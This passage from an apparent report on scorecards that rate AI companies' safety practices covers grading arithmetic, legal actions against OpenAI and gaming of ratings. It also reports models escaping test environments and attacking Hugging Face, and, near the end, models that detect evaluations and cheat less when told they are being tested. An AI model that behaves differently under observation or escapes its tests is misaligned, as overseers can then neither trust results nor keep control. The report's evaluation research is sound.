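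Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can judge developers that signed the code of practice against its commitments. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. But according to NPR, the Act only recommends that large developers use outside evaluators.

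#### A test of California's law

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its safety framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework calls for special safeguards against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety work once it reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

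OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it published with the model. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

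The two sides largely agree about what OpenAI did. They disagree about what a clause in its framework required and whether the model met one of the conditions. An auditor with internal access could help determine whether the model met the condition by examining the autonomy tests, and a court could settle the clause's meaning. Only the attorney general can sue over this kind of violation, so the Midas Project cannot bring the case itself. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

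A rater could record the dispute before a court rules on it, listing the alleged breach as unresolved and marking down the clause as unclear. The rater could also note that OpenAI published its clarification with the model, so nobody outside the company could have relied on the new reading beforehand. OpenAI has since changed its public position on SB 53. It lobbied against the law in 2025, but in August 2026 it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune.

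#### Investigations after the July attacks

The attack on Hugging Face led to stronger action at the end of September, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models.

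Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that this created a public nuisance and broke a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards.

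So far, the lawsuit has established only what OpenAI has admitted. Its main value to a rater may come later, if it makes internal emails, test plans or sworn testimony public. These could show whether staff warned of the danger and who decided to go ahead, which outsiders could hardly learn otherwise. A settlement could keep much of this material secret.

Federal and European authorities are also seeking evidence. CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

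Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act exempts research, including the tests from which the companies' models escaped. If those lawyers are right, the Commission's new powers may not cover the internal models that outside testers also cannot access.

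## Combining the findings into a grade and checking the rater

Once raters have established what each company did, they have to present it in a form readers can compare. Few people will read several dozen findings about each of nine companies, so most raters also publish a grade. The AI Safety Index of July 2026 is a useful example because its publisher gives enough detail for outsiders to redo part of the arithmetic behind the grades.

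### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on 37 indicators. It chose the companies mainly from Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and included at least one from each of North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten at the time. Thirty-five indicators came from the previous edition, and the two new ones cover serious incidents and military use. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July.

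The indicators fall into six domains, and the grading takes four steps:

1. The institute's staff compile the evidence on each company, indicator by indicator.
2. Seven outside experts read the evidence. Each expert grades only the domains in his or her field, giving every company one letter per domain.
3. The institute averages the experts' grades for each domain.
4. It averages the six domain scores, which count equally.

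The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so one expert may base a governance grade mostly on whistleblowing and another mostly on the company's legal structure. The experts do not grade single indicators, so a reader can look up the evidence on, say, testing before release but cannot find out how much it affected a company's grade. The experts apply absolute standards, so every company could in principle get an A.

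| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) |
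| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) |

The experts thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models much more thoroughly than the other companies did. But no company had run a human uplift trial on its flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

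The existential safety domain covers preparation for extreme risks from AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". These companies still scored above the others because they had done more safety research and given more support to outside researchers, which partly made up for the lack of a strategy in the domain's grade.

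### How much of the grade depends on words

The table sorts the Index's indicators by whether they measure words (the first three rungs of the ladder described earlier), deeds, or both. Deeds include disclosures and the measured behavior of models. The institute does not sort its indicators this way, and another reader might classify a few of them differently.

| Domain | Words | Both | Deeds | An example |
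|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 0 | 6 | Testing a model for dangerous capabilities (deed) |
| Current harms | 0 | 1 | 8 | How well models score on safety benchmarks (deed) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 | Setting thresholds in a published policy (words) |
| Existential safety | 1 | 0 | 3 | Publishing a strategy for extreme risks (words) |
| Governance | 2 | 1 | 1 | Having a good whistleblowing policy (words) |
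| Information sharing | 3 | 3 | 4 | Signing the EU's code of practice (words) |
| **Total** | **10** | **5** | **22** | |

Words account for 27% of the indicators. If an expert weighted the indicators in each domain equally, words would account for 34% of the overall grade, because four of the ten indicators that rate words make up a whole domain.

Half of the indicators under information sharing concern voluntary cooperation. They cover the Seoul commitments, reporting to the G7, signing the EU's code, answering the institute's own survey, and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Signing the code and endorsing the statement measure only what a company says, not what it does. With equal weights, the five indicators would make up about 8% of the grade.

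The experts also slightly raised the safety-framework scores of the four companies that have no framework, because these companies had signed safety commitments. One expert dismissed the commitments as "generic". The increase was too small to lift DeepSeek or Mistral above an F.

The institute's own findings are a reason for it to stop awarding this credit. It compared the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that companies' stated commitments are an unreliable guide to what they do.

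### Recalculating the grades

The Index uses the American grade-point scale, on which an A is worth 4.0, a B- 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. Anthropic's six published letter grades average (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the published letter grades and do not appear in the Index.

| Company | Published score | Average of six letters | Average without information sharing | Lowest domain |
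|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 | F |

#### What rounding does

All nine recalculated averages are below the published ones, probably because the institute rounds every score down to the next letter. A domain score of 2.6, for example, becomes a C+. The overall grades fit this rule too. Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- than to a C+, but the institute published a C+.

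If the institute had rounded to the nearest letter grade instead of down, six of the nine overall grades would be higher. Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail. One of the Index's main findings, that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed, therefore depends on the rounding rule. Rounding down is legitimate, but a reader who sees only the letters cannot tell how much the rounding affects the results.

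Cut-offs also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points. If four experts graded each domain, one of them could have raised OpenAI's overall grade by giving it a B- instead of a C in a single domain, which would have added about 0.03 points (0.7/24). The order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is even less certain, because Z.ai leads by 0.01 in the published scores but trails by 0.11 in the average of the letter grades. A rater should list companies this close as tied.

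#### What happens without information sharing

Leaving out information sharing lowers every company's average but does not change the order. We can also use the published scores to correct roughly for the rounding. After that correction, Google DeepMind would drop from a C to a C-, Meta might drop from a D+ to a D, and the other seven companies would keep their grades. Mistral's zero is partly due to rounding, since an F covers everything below 0.7. Its published score implies an average of about 0.2 in the other five domains.

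The credit for signatures and endorsements therefore did little to determine who came out ahead in July. That is reassuring about this edition, but a company close to a cut-off could still gain a grade by signing something.

#### What happens if the weakest domain decides

If each company's grade were its lowest domain grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and everyone else an F. Readers could no longer use the grades to distinguish Meta, which earned a C- for its safety framework, from Mistral, which has no framework.

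This rule would also make most of the Index redundant. No company scored lower in any domain than it did in existential safety, so that domain alone would set all nine grades. A company could greatly improve its testing or its whistleblowing policy without changing its grade.

### When a strong mark should offset a weak one

An average is a form of compensatory scoring, because a high mark in one domain can offset a low mark in another. With six equally weighted domains, a company could fall from a C to an F in existential safety and keep its overall score by gaining 0.4 points in each of the other five.

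That is reasonable when the things measured can replace one another. A company that hires two excellent outside testers may not need a third. But it is a mistake when each thing is necessary. To keep an agreement to pause at a danger threshold, a company has to notice that its model has crossed the threshold and then stop. The next table gives invented chances of noticing and of stopping for three companies, and assumes that the two are independent.

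| Company | Chance it notices | Chance it then stops | Average | Lower of the two | Chance that it pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% | 9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| C | 100% | 40% | 70% | 40% | 40% |

The average rates A and B equally, although B is almost three times as likely to pause. Using the lower figure corrects that error but wrongly ranks B above C. Multiplying the two chances gives the right order, but raters seldom have figures good enough to multiply.

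Lowest-mark scoring is also very sensitive to mistakes. AI Lab Watch (2025) scored seven companies in seven categories. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic 27% overall and Google DeepMind 21%, but their lowest category scores were 3% and 4%. A lowest-mark rule would therefore have put Google DeepMind first by one percentage point, based on scores that the site's author described as "largely judgment calls".

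A compromise is to set a few minimum conditions and average everything else. A rater might cap a company's grade at D unless it has a pause threshold that outsiders can check, gives independent testers access before release, and reports serious incidents. The rater would then grade companies that meet all three conditions on their average for everything else.

The rater should choose the conditions before looking at the results, since otherwise it could pick ones that a particular company fails. It should also choose only a few. If the rater has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a deserving company on each condition, and the errors are independent, the company has a 5% chance of getting a D with one condition and a 23% chance with five.

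### Why raters disagree

People who argue about scorecards often argue about weights. Research on ratings of corporate sustainability suggests that weights are usually the smallest part of the problem. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six prominent agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance matters. An early version of the study covered five agencies and found that their ratings had an average correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, according to MIT Sloan. The researchers sorted the agencies' indicators into a common set of categories, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts:

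| Source of disagreement | Share | What it would look like in AI ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | Two raters assess outside testing, but one counts the testers' days of access and the other asks whether they could publish |
| Scope | 38% | One rater includes military use and the other leaves it out |
| Weights | 6% | Both include military use, but one counts it three times as much |

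The scores from AI Lab Watch fit this pattern. Its author gave risk assessment 27% of the total and planning only 6%. If all seven categories counted equally, Anthropic would get 26% instead of 27%, Google DeepMind 20% instead of 21%, and OpenAI 15% instead of 17%. The ranking would stay the same, except that xAI would tie with Meta. Raters of AI companies would therefore probably do better to work on pass rules and evidence than to fine-tune weights. The exact shares may not carry over, because AI scorecards differ widely in scope. SaferAI, for example, now rates only companies' safety frameworks.

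Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, in which a company with a high score in one category tends to get high scores from the same rater in the others (Wang 2022, *The Divergence of ESG Ratings*). A rater's general opinion of the company seems to influence the separate scores. The Index may have this problem too. Anthropic led five of the six domains, and OpenAI led the other, risk assessment. This could mean that Anthropic is better in most respects or that experts who think well of it graded it generously. A rater can reduce the effect by scoring every company on one indicator before moving to the next, and by giving different domains to different scorers.

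Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) opposed using a single official method to resolve disagreements among sustainability ratings, because it would fix an imperfect measure in place, make that measure easier for companies to manipulate, and discourage research into better ones. They also found that the ratings contain real information despite the noise. A reader can therefore learn more from several imperfect scorecards than from one.

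Combining scorecards works best if they make separate mistakes. If two raters' errors are equally large and unrelated, averaging their scores halves the variance of the error. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of it. AI raters share a good deal of material. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and the evidence behind them, from SaferAI, and it used AI Lab Watch's list of technical safety research. The institute's experts did their own grading, but if SaferAI overlooked a clause in a company's framework, the experts could easily have missed it too. Agreement between the institute's Index and SaferAI is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between independent raters would be.

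### Seven checks on a rater

A company that gets a bad grade will want to know whether the rater did its work properly, and everyone else should too. The table shows the results of seven checks on the Index and on AI Lab Watch, which Zach Stein-Perlman ran alone.

| Check | AI Safety Index | AI Lab Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Can readers see the evidence behind each score? | Yes, for every indicator | Yes, by clicking on a company or category |
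| Did at least two people score independently? | A panel of seven shared the domains, but their individual grades are confidential | No |
| Could companies reply before publication? | They could answer a survey, but the method has no stage for checking draft findings | No formal stage |
| Did the rater test whether other choices would change the result? | No test published | No test published, but readers could run their own from the printed weights |
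| Does the rater have financial or political interests in the result? | Yes, it campaigns for AI regulation | No funding or affiliation, and the author stated his own worries about AI |
| Does the rater correct errors? | It gives an address for corrections, but some slips remain | The author updated the site and dated the scores |
| Will the rating continue? | Four editions since November 2024 | Last updated on 15 September 2025 |

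#### Scorers and their disagreements

An average doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Three experts who all give a C produce the same average as three who give an A, a C and an F, but in the second case the grade mostly reflects their disagreement.

The July Index contains at least one disagreement of this kind. When the experts graded the governance of companies that disclose very little, some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there, so the experts were in effect applying different rules to missing information. The institute has a good reason to keep individual grades confidential, since companies might put pressure on an expert who marked them down. But it could still publish the highest and lowest grade for each domain without names.

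Raters who use yes-or-no indicators should also allow for agreement by chance. The two scorers in the White House study agreed on 75.6% of their marks. If each had given passes at random to 53% of cases, the study's average score, they would still have agreed about half the time. By that rough estimate, they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is respectable for such vague promises but much less impressive than the raw 75.6%.

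#### Replies and corrections

A rater should send each company its draft findings, allow perhaps two weeks for factual corrections, and print any remaining objection beside the score. A survey lets a company volunteer information but gives it no chance to correct the rater's misreading of a document. Without this review, companies reply through the press, where they rarely address particular findings. When reporters asked about the December 2025 edition, Google DeepMind said it would keep improving safety as its models advance, and xAI sent what looked like an automatic message, "Legacy media lies", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

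The July Index has several small errors a final check could have caught. The text of the report gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but the table gives it a C. The summary puts the best grade in existential safety at C-, but the best in the table is a D+. The report also puts the number of companies at eight, but it covers nine. The Future of Life Institute's website has the right number of companies but repeats the existential safety error. None of these errors changes a score, but the one about OpenAI is still awkward because readers are likely to notice the company's drop from a C+ to a C.

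#### A scorecard run by one person

AI Lab Watch did well on openness because its author published his categories, weights and evidence and was frank about the limits of his scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), he announced that he had rebuilt the site from scratch, and wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the site as a collection of information.

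A commenter asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman answered that they conveyed a lot of information and were much better than nothing. One of the site's designers added that the numbers helped readers find the interesting parts. Another commenter asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the discussion answered. A rater should be able to answer that question. For example, 100% could mean that a company meets every listed condition on the available evidence, which is different from being safe.

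The site's main weakness was that it depended on one person's time. Stein-Perlman now does research for philanthropists, and the scores stopped in September 2025. They don't cover Anthropic's retreat from its pause pledge or any of the training pauses of 2026. The institute had to add later research to his list when it compiled the July Index.

A coordination standard needs a rater that lasts, because years may pass before a pledge to pause has to be kept. Companies have less reason to worry about breaking a promise if they expect the rater to be gone by then. A small rater can prepare for the possibility that it will close by publishing its data in a reusable form, dating every score, and arranging in advance for another organization to take over the record of pledges.

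### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index's approach penalizes open-source efforts like its own. The company releases the weights of its models, so customers can adjust them and add the safety controls they need. Mistral also argued that it is risky for a few companies to decide "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone, and that open models, which outsiders can examine, are a check on that power.

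The objection is partly valid for some indicators. One measures whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning (training it further). A company can hardly prevent that once anyone can download the weights. Open weights also give outside researchers more access than most closed companies allow, and a fair scorecard would credit that.

But most of Mistral's low marks have little to do with openness. A company that publishes its weights can still test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, write a safety framework and protect whistleblowers. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and they got a C- for current harms, the domain that includes the fine-tuning indicator. Mistral got an F in that domain, but even an A would have raised its overall score only to between 0.88 and 1.00, about level with those two companies or slightly above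 them.

A rater of coordination standards has a further reason to treat open models differently. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers stop giving full access to models similar to one that has failed its tests, but a company cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. The rater can mark a company down for this without judging whether open models are good for the world, provided that the indicator directly measures whether the company could still withdraw the model.

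### Whether an advocacy group should be the grader

The Future of Life Institute openly takes a position on AI. Its chair, Max Tegmark, said when announcing the July results that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff". Fortune (2025) reported that he has also called for an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would require companies to prove their models are safe before selling them. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and the Index includes an indicator on how companies engage with such regulation.

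The institute says it wants the Index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Its main safeguard is that outside volunteer experts decide the grades. It also publishes the evidence, so a company can show where a grade seems unfair. The institute does not appear to favor its supporters. Elon Musk's company xAI got an F even though, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Musk was an early supporter of the institute.

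These replies address only part of the worry, because the institute chooses the indicators, the evidence and the experts. It says it picked experts without conflicts of interest, but one of them, Sneha Revanur, leads the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, publicly disputed OpenAI's defense of its GPT-5.3-Codex release. This does not show that Revanur graded OpenAI unfairly, but readers cannot check because the individual grades are confidential.

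If the experts are unusually worried about AI, they will probably grade every company harshly. This would lower all the grades but might not change their order, so a skeptical reader can put more trust in Anthropic's large lead over Mistral than in the C+ given to the best company.

It might not be possible to find a rater with no opinions about AI, and one paid by the companies would have a worse conflict of interest. The institute could more easily remove the indicators in which it has a direct stake. According to Fortune, it recruited public figures to sign an October 2025 statement against work that could lead to superintelligence, and the Index scores companies on whether they endorsed that statement. It also scores them on whether they answered the institute's survey. If the indicators within the domain have equal weights, dropping both would change a company's overall score by at most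 0.13 points. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, so it would still rank first.

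## How a company can raise its score without keeping the standard

If the AI Safety Index stopped giving credit for signatures and endorsements, most of its remaining indicators would measure what companies do. Companies could still virtue-signal, though doing something is usually harder than promising it. A company that mainly wants to look good can choose the actions that earn the most points for the least effort. For example, it might test its models thoroughly and then do little about what the tests find.

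The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a similar problem in British monetary policy in 1975, when he wrote that statistical relationships tended to break down once the authorities tried to use them for control, even if they had held for years. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the same way, an indicator may track safety well until companies start trying to raise their scores on it.

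### Why rewarding one task can damage another

In a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained one way this happens. If two tasks compete for a worker's time and the employer can measure only one, rewarding that one more strongly draws effort away from the other. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test leaves out.

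Suppose an AI company has a safety team of ten. Some run evaluations that the company publishes, which a scorecard can measure. The others build internal safeguards, such as monitoring, which the scorecard cannot measure. The company gains 10*e* − *e*²/2 from having *e* people on evaluations and 10*s* − *s*²/2 from having *s* people on safeguards, so each extra person on a task adds less than the one before. The scorecard adds a reward of *w* for each person on evaluations.

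The company moves people to evaluations until another person would add the same amount to either task, which happens when 10 − *e* + *w* = 10 − *s*. Since *e* + *s* = 10, this gives *e* = 5 + *w*/2 and *s* = 5 − *w*/2.

| Reward *w* | People on evaluations | People on safeguards | Protection (*e* × *s*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

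The last column assumes that protection requires both evaluations to find problems and safeguards to contain them. As the reward rises from 0 to 10, the rater sees twice as much evaluation work while protection falls to zero.

The harm occurs only because the tasks compete for the same ten people. If the company could hire any number of safety staff at a cost of 5 each, then with a reward of 4 it would put 9 people on evaluations and still keep 5 on safeguards. A scorecard is therefore most likely to do harm when skilled staff and computing power are scarce, as they probably are just before a major release.

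Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who can't measure one of two tasks may do best to reward the other only weakly. A rater can also try to measure the neglected task. If the scorecard gave a reward of *v* for each person on safeguards, *e* would be 5 + (*w* − *v*)/2, and equal rewards would restore the even split. This is a good reason to include indicators on internal safeguards even if only an auditor can check them.

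### Meeting the letter of a promise

A company can also raise its score without shifting any effort, by doing only what an indicator requires. Critics accuse OpenAI of this. In October 2025 the company restructured into a for-profit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, set conditions for not objecting, and he and OpenAI signed them in a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The watchdog group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts 20 concessions in this agreement and a parallel one with Delaware.

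One concession required the Foundation to add, within a year, a director who does not also sit on the corporation's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. This raised the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board from one to two, out of 11. The October 2026 *OpenAI Report Card* concluded that OpenAI had met "the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent".

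The card probably comes from EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California civic groups that campaigns for independent control of OpenAI's nonprofit assets. The card's writers call a May 2026 letter to Bonta their own, and the coalition has written to him several times. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition also asked him to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which the card also criticizes.

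OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote when the restructuring was complete that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit", as quoted in Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions ensured that safety would be a priority. Both statements are a year older than the card, so neither is a response to it. But OpenAI can fairly point out that it met the requirement early, and that it chose someone known for taking AI's dangers seriously, which a company that wanted a docile board would be unlikely to do.

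A rater should record this promise as kept. The clause is flawed because it counts directors, when its apparent purpose was to make the Foundation more independent. A rater can suspect that a company is meeting only the letter of a promise when it does exactly the required amount and the promise has little of its intended effect. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still have duties to both organizations, including two who joined in July. A better indicator would be whether most directors sit only on the Foundation's board. A more demanding one would be whether the Foundation has ever delayed a release that the corporation wanted.

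Precise promises are especially easy to satisfy in this way. The same agreement also requires the Foundation to staff its Safety and Security Committee properly, which is closer to what people care about, but nobody can say exactly when a committee has enough staff. A rater can base the score on the precise requirement and print beside it a short judgment of whether the company served that requirement's purpose.

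### Disclosing the least harmful facts

A company may disclose a lot and still leave out what matters most. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, a 2016 study by Christopher Marquis, Michael Toffel and Yanhua Zhou, looked for this among 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. It measured selective disclosure as the difference between the share of relevant environmental indicators a company disclosed and the share of its environmental damage that the disclosed indicators covered.

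A working paper by Marquis and Toffel gives the example of a railroad company that produces 27 pollutants and discloses 22 of them, or 81%. If those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage, the difference between the two shares is 0.30. The company looks very open, but the five pollutants it left out cause almost half of the damage.

*The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure* (2016) found that the worst polluters were less likely than other companies to disclose selectively, even though they have the most to hide. It attributes this to closer scrutiny from regulators and campaigners, which makes selective disclosure harder to get away with. The worst polluters were especially unlikely to disclose selectively in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. The study can't prove that scrutiny was the cause, and its damage figures are estimates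 from a commercial model. Still, it suggests that a rater should also look for selective disclosure at well-regarded AI companies, particularly those that few outsiders examine.

There may already be a case in AI. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, but did not. If the allegation is right, a scorecard that counted OpenAI's safety documents could give it a high mark even though one of the most important was missing.

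Raters can counter selective disclosure by deciding how much each disclosure counts before they know what each company has disclosed. Suppose they want companies to publish ten test results. They assign 30 points to each of the two most important, on sabotage and biological weapons, and 5 points to each of the other eight. A company that publishes only those eight gets 40%, instead of the 80% it would get if all ten counted equally.

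Raters should not score companies only on the difference between the two shares. Marquis and Toffel found that their results barely changed when they left out companies that disclosed nothing, but a scorecard based only on the difference would give those companies a perfect mark, because their difference is zero, the same as for a company that discloses everything.

### Choosing easy cases

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and later each surgeon's. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, so that hospitals would not look worse for taking difficult cases. But a surgeon can see risks that are missing from the state's data, and can lower their death rate by turning away the patients who have them.

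An invented example shows how much avoiding hard cases can distort a score. A surgeon has 80 fairly healthy patients, of whom 1% die after surgery, and 20 very sick ones, of whom 10% die. The overall death rate is 2.8%. If the surgeon stops operating on the sick patients, the published rate falls to 1%. But if 20% of the sick patients die without surgery, expected deaths among all 100 patients rise from 2.8 to 4.8.

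*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested whether something like this had happened. Earlier studies had mostly looked at patients who had surgery, and some found dramatic improvements in New York. Dranove and colleagues also followed elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. People who have heart attacks usually go to the nearest hospital regardless of the scorecard, so surgeons could not easily change who was in this group. The researchers compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994.

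They found that bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5% less sick, relative to patients elsewhere, measured by their hospital use in the year before. Heart attack patients showed no such decline. The chance that a heart attack patient would have a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the entire increase. In a separate survey cited in the paper, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

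Sicker patients' rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. The evidence that more of them died was weaker, since their death rate rose significantly in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. The report cards also had a benefit, because more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which probably gave better care. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

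An AI company could similarly send outside testers its safer models and keep a riskier one for internal use. A rater might notice that the models outsiders test are less capable than the ones the company's own staff rely on. The remedy is to start from the full group, as the heart study did with everyone at risk. A rater can ask for a list of every model the company trained with more than a set amount of computing power, including internal models, and score the share that outsiders tested. An auditor would have to confirm that the list is complete.

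### Behaving differently under test

Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to run the pollution controls fully only during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped to expose the difference by measuring cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads.

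Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave differently even if nobody at the company wants it to. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from its pre-release model tests. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of episodes. This makes good results harder to trust, though it does not show that the model behaved differently in those episodes.

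Some tests have found that models behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the tester added a line saying the situation was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single situation, so the evidence is tentative.

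Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in an OpenAI test of whether they respected warnings and in similar real work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

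This seems to be because the models often guessed the test's purpose wrong. When a model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it took the warnings for a trick. In another experiment, telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose changed their results considerably. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

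If tests can be off by 10 points or more in either direction, a rater should not give much weight to a 5-point difference between two companies' models. Comparing test results with records of real use is like measuring Volkswagen's emissions on the road instead of in the lab. OpenAI has started to make this comparison, but an outside rater would need an auditor with access to the records.

Companies can also make the tests more realistic. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic uses scenarios based on real internal transcripts. But Anthropic warned that its methods for measuring whether models recognize tests are imperfect, so this may happen more often than researchers think.

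### When a safety score mostly measures capability

A company can also raise some safety scores just by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues used general capability tests to give each of dozens of models a single capability score, then calculated how closely scores on various safety benchmarks correlated with it. Many correlated closely, including those on a popular test of truthfulness, so a company could present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. More capable models did worse on some other measures, for example because they knew more that would be useful for making weapons.

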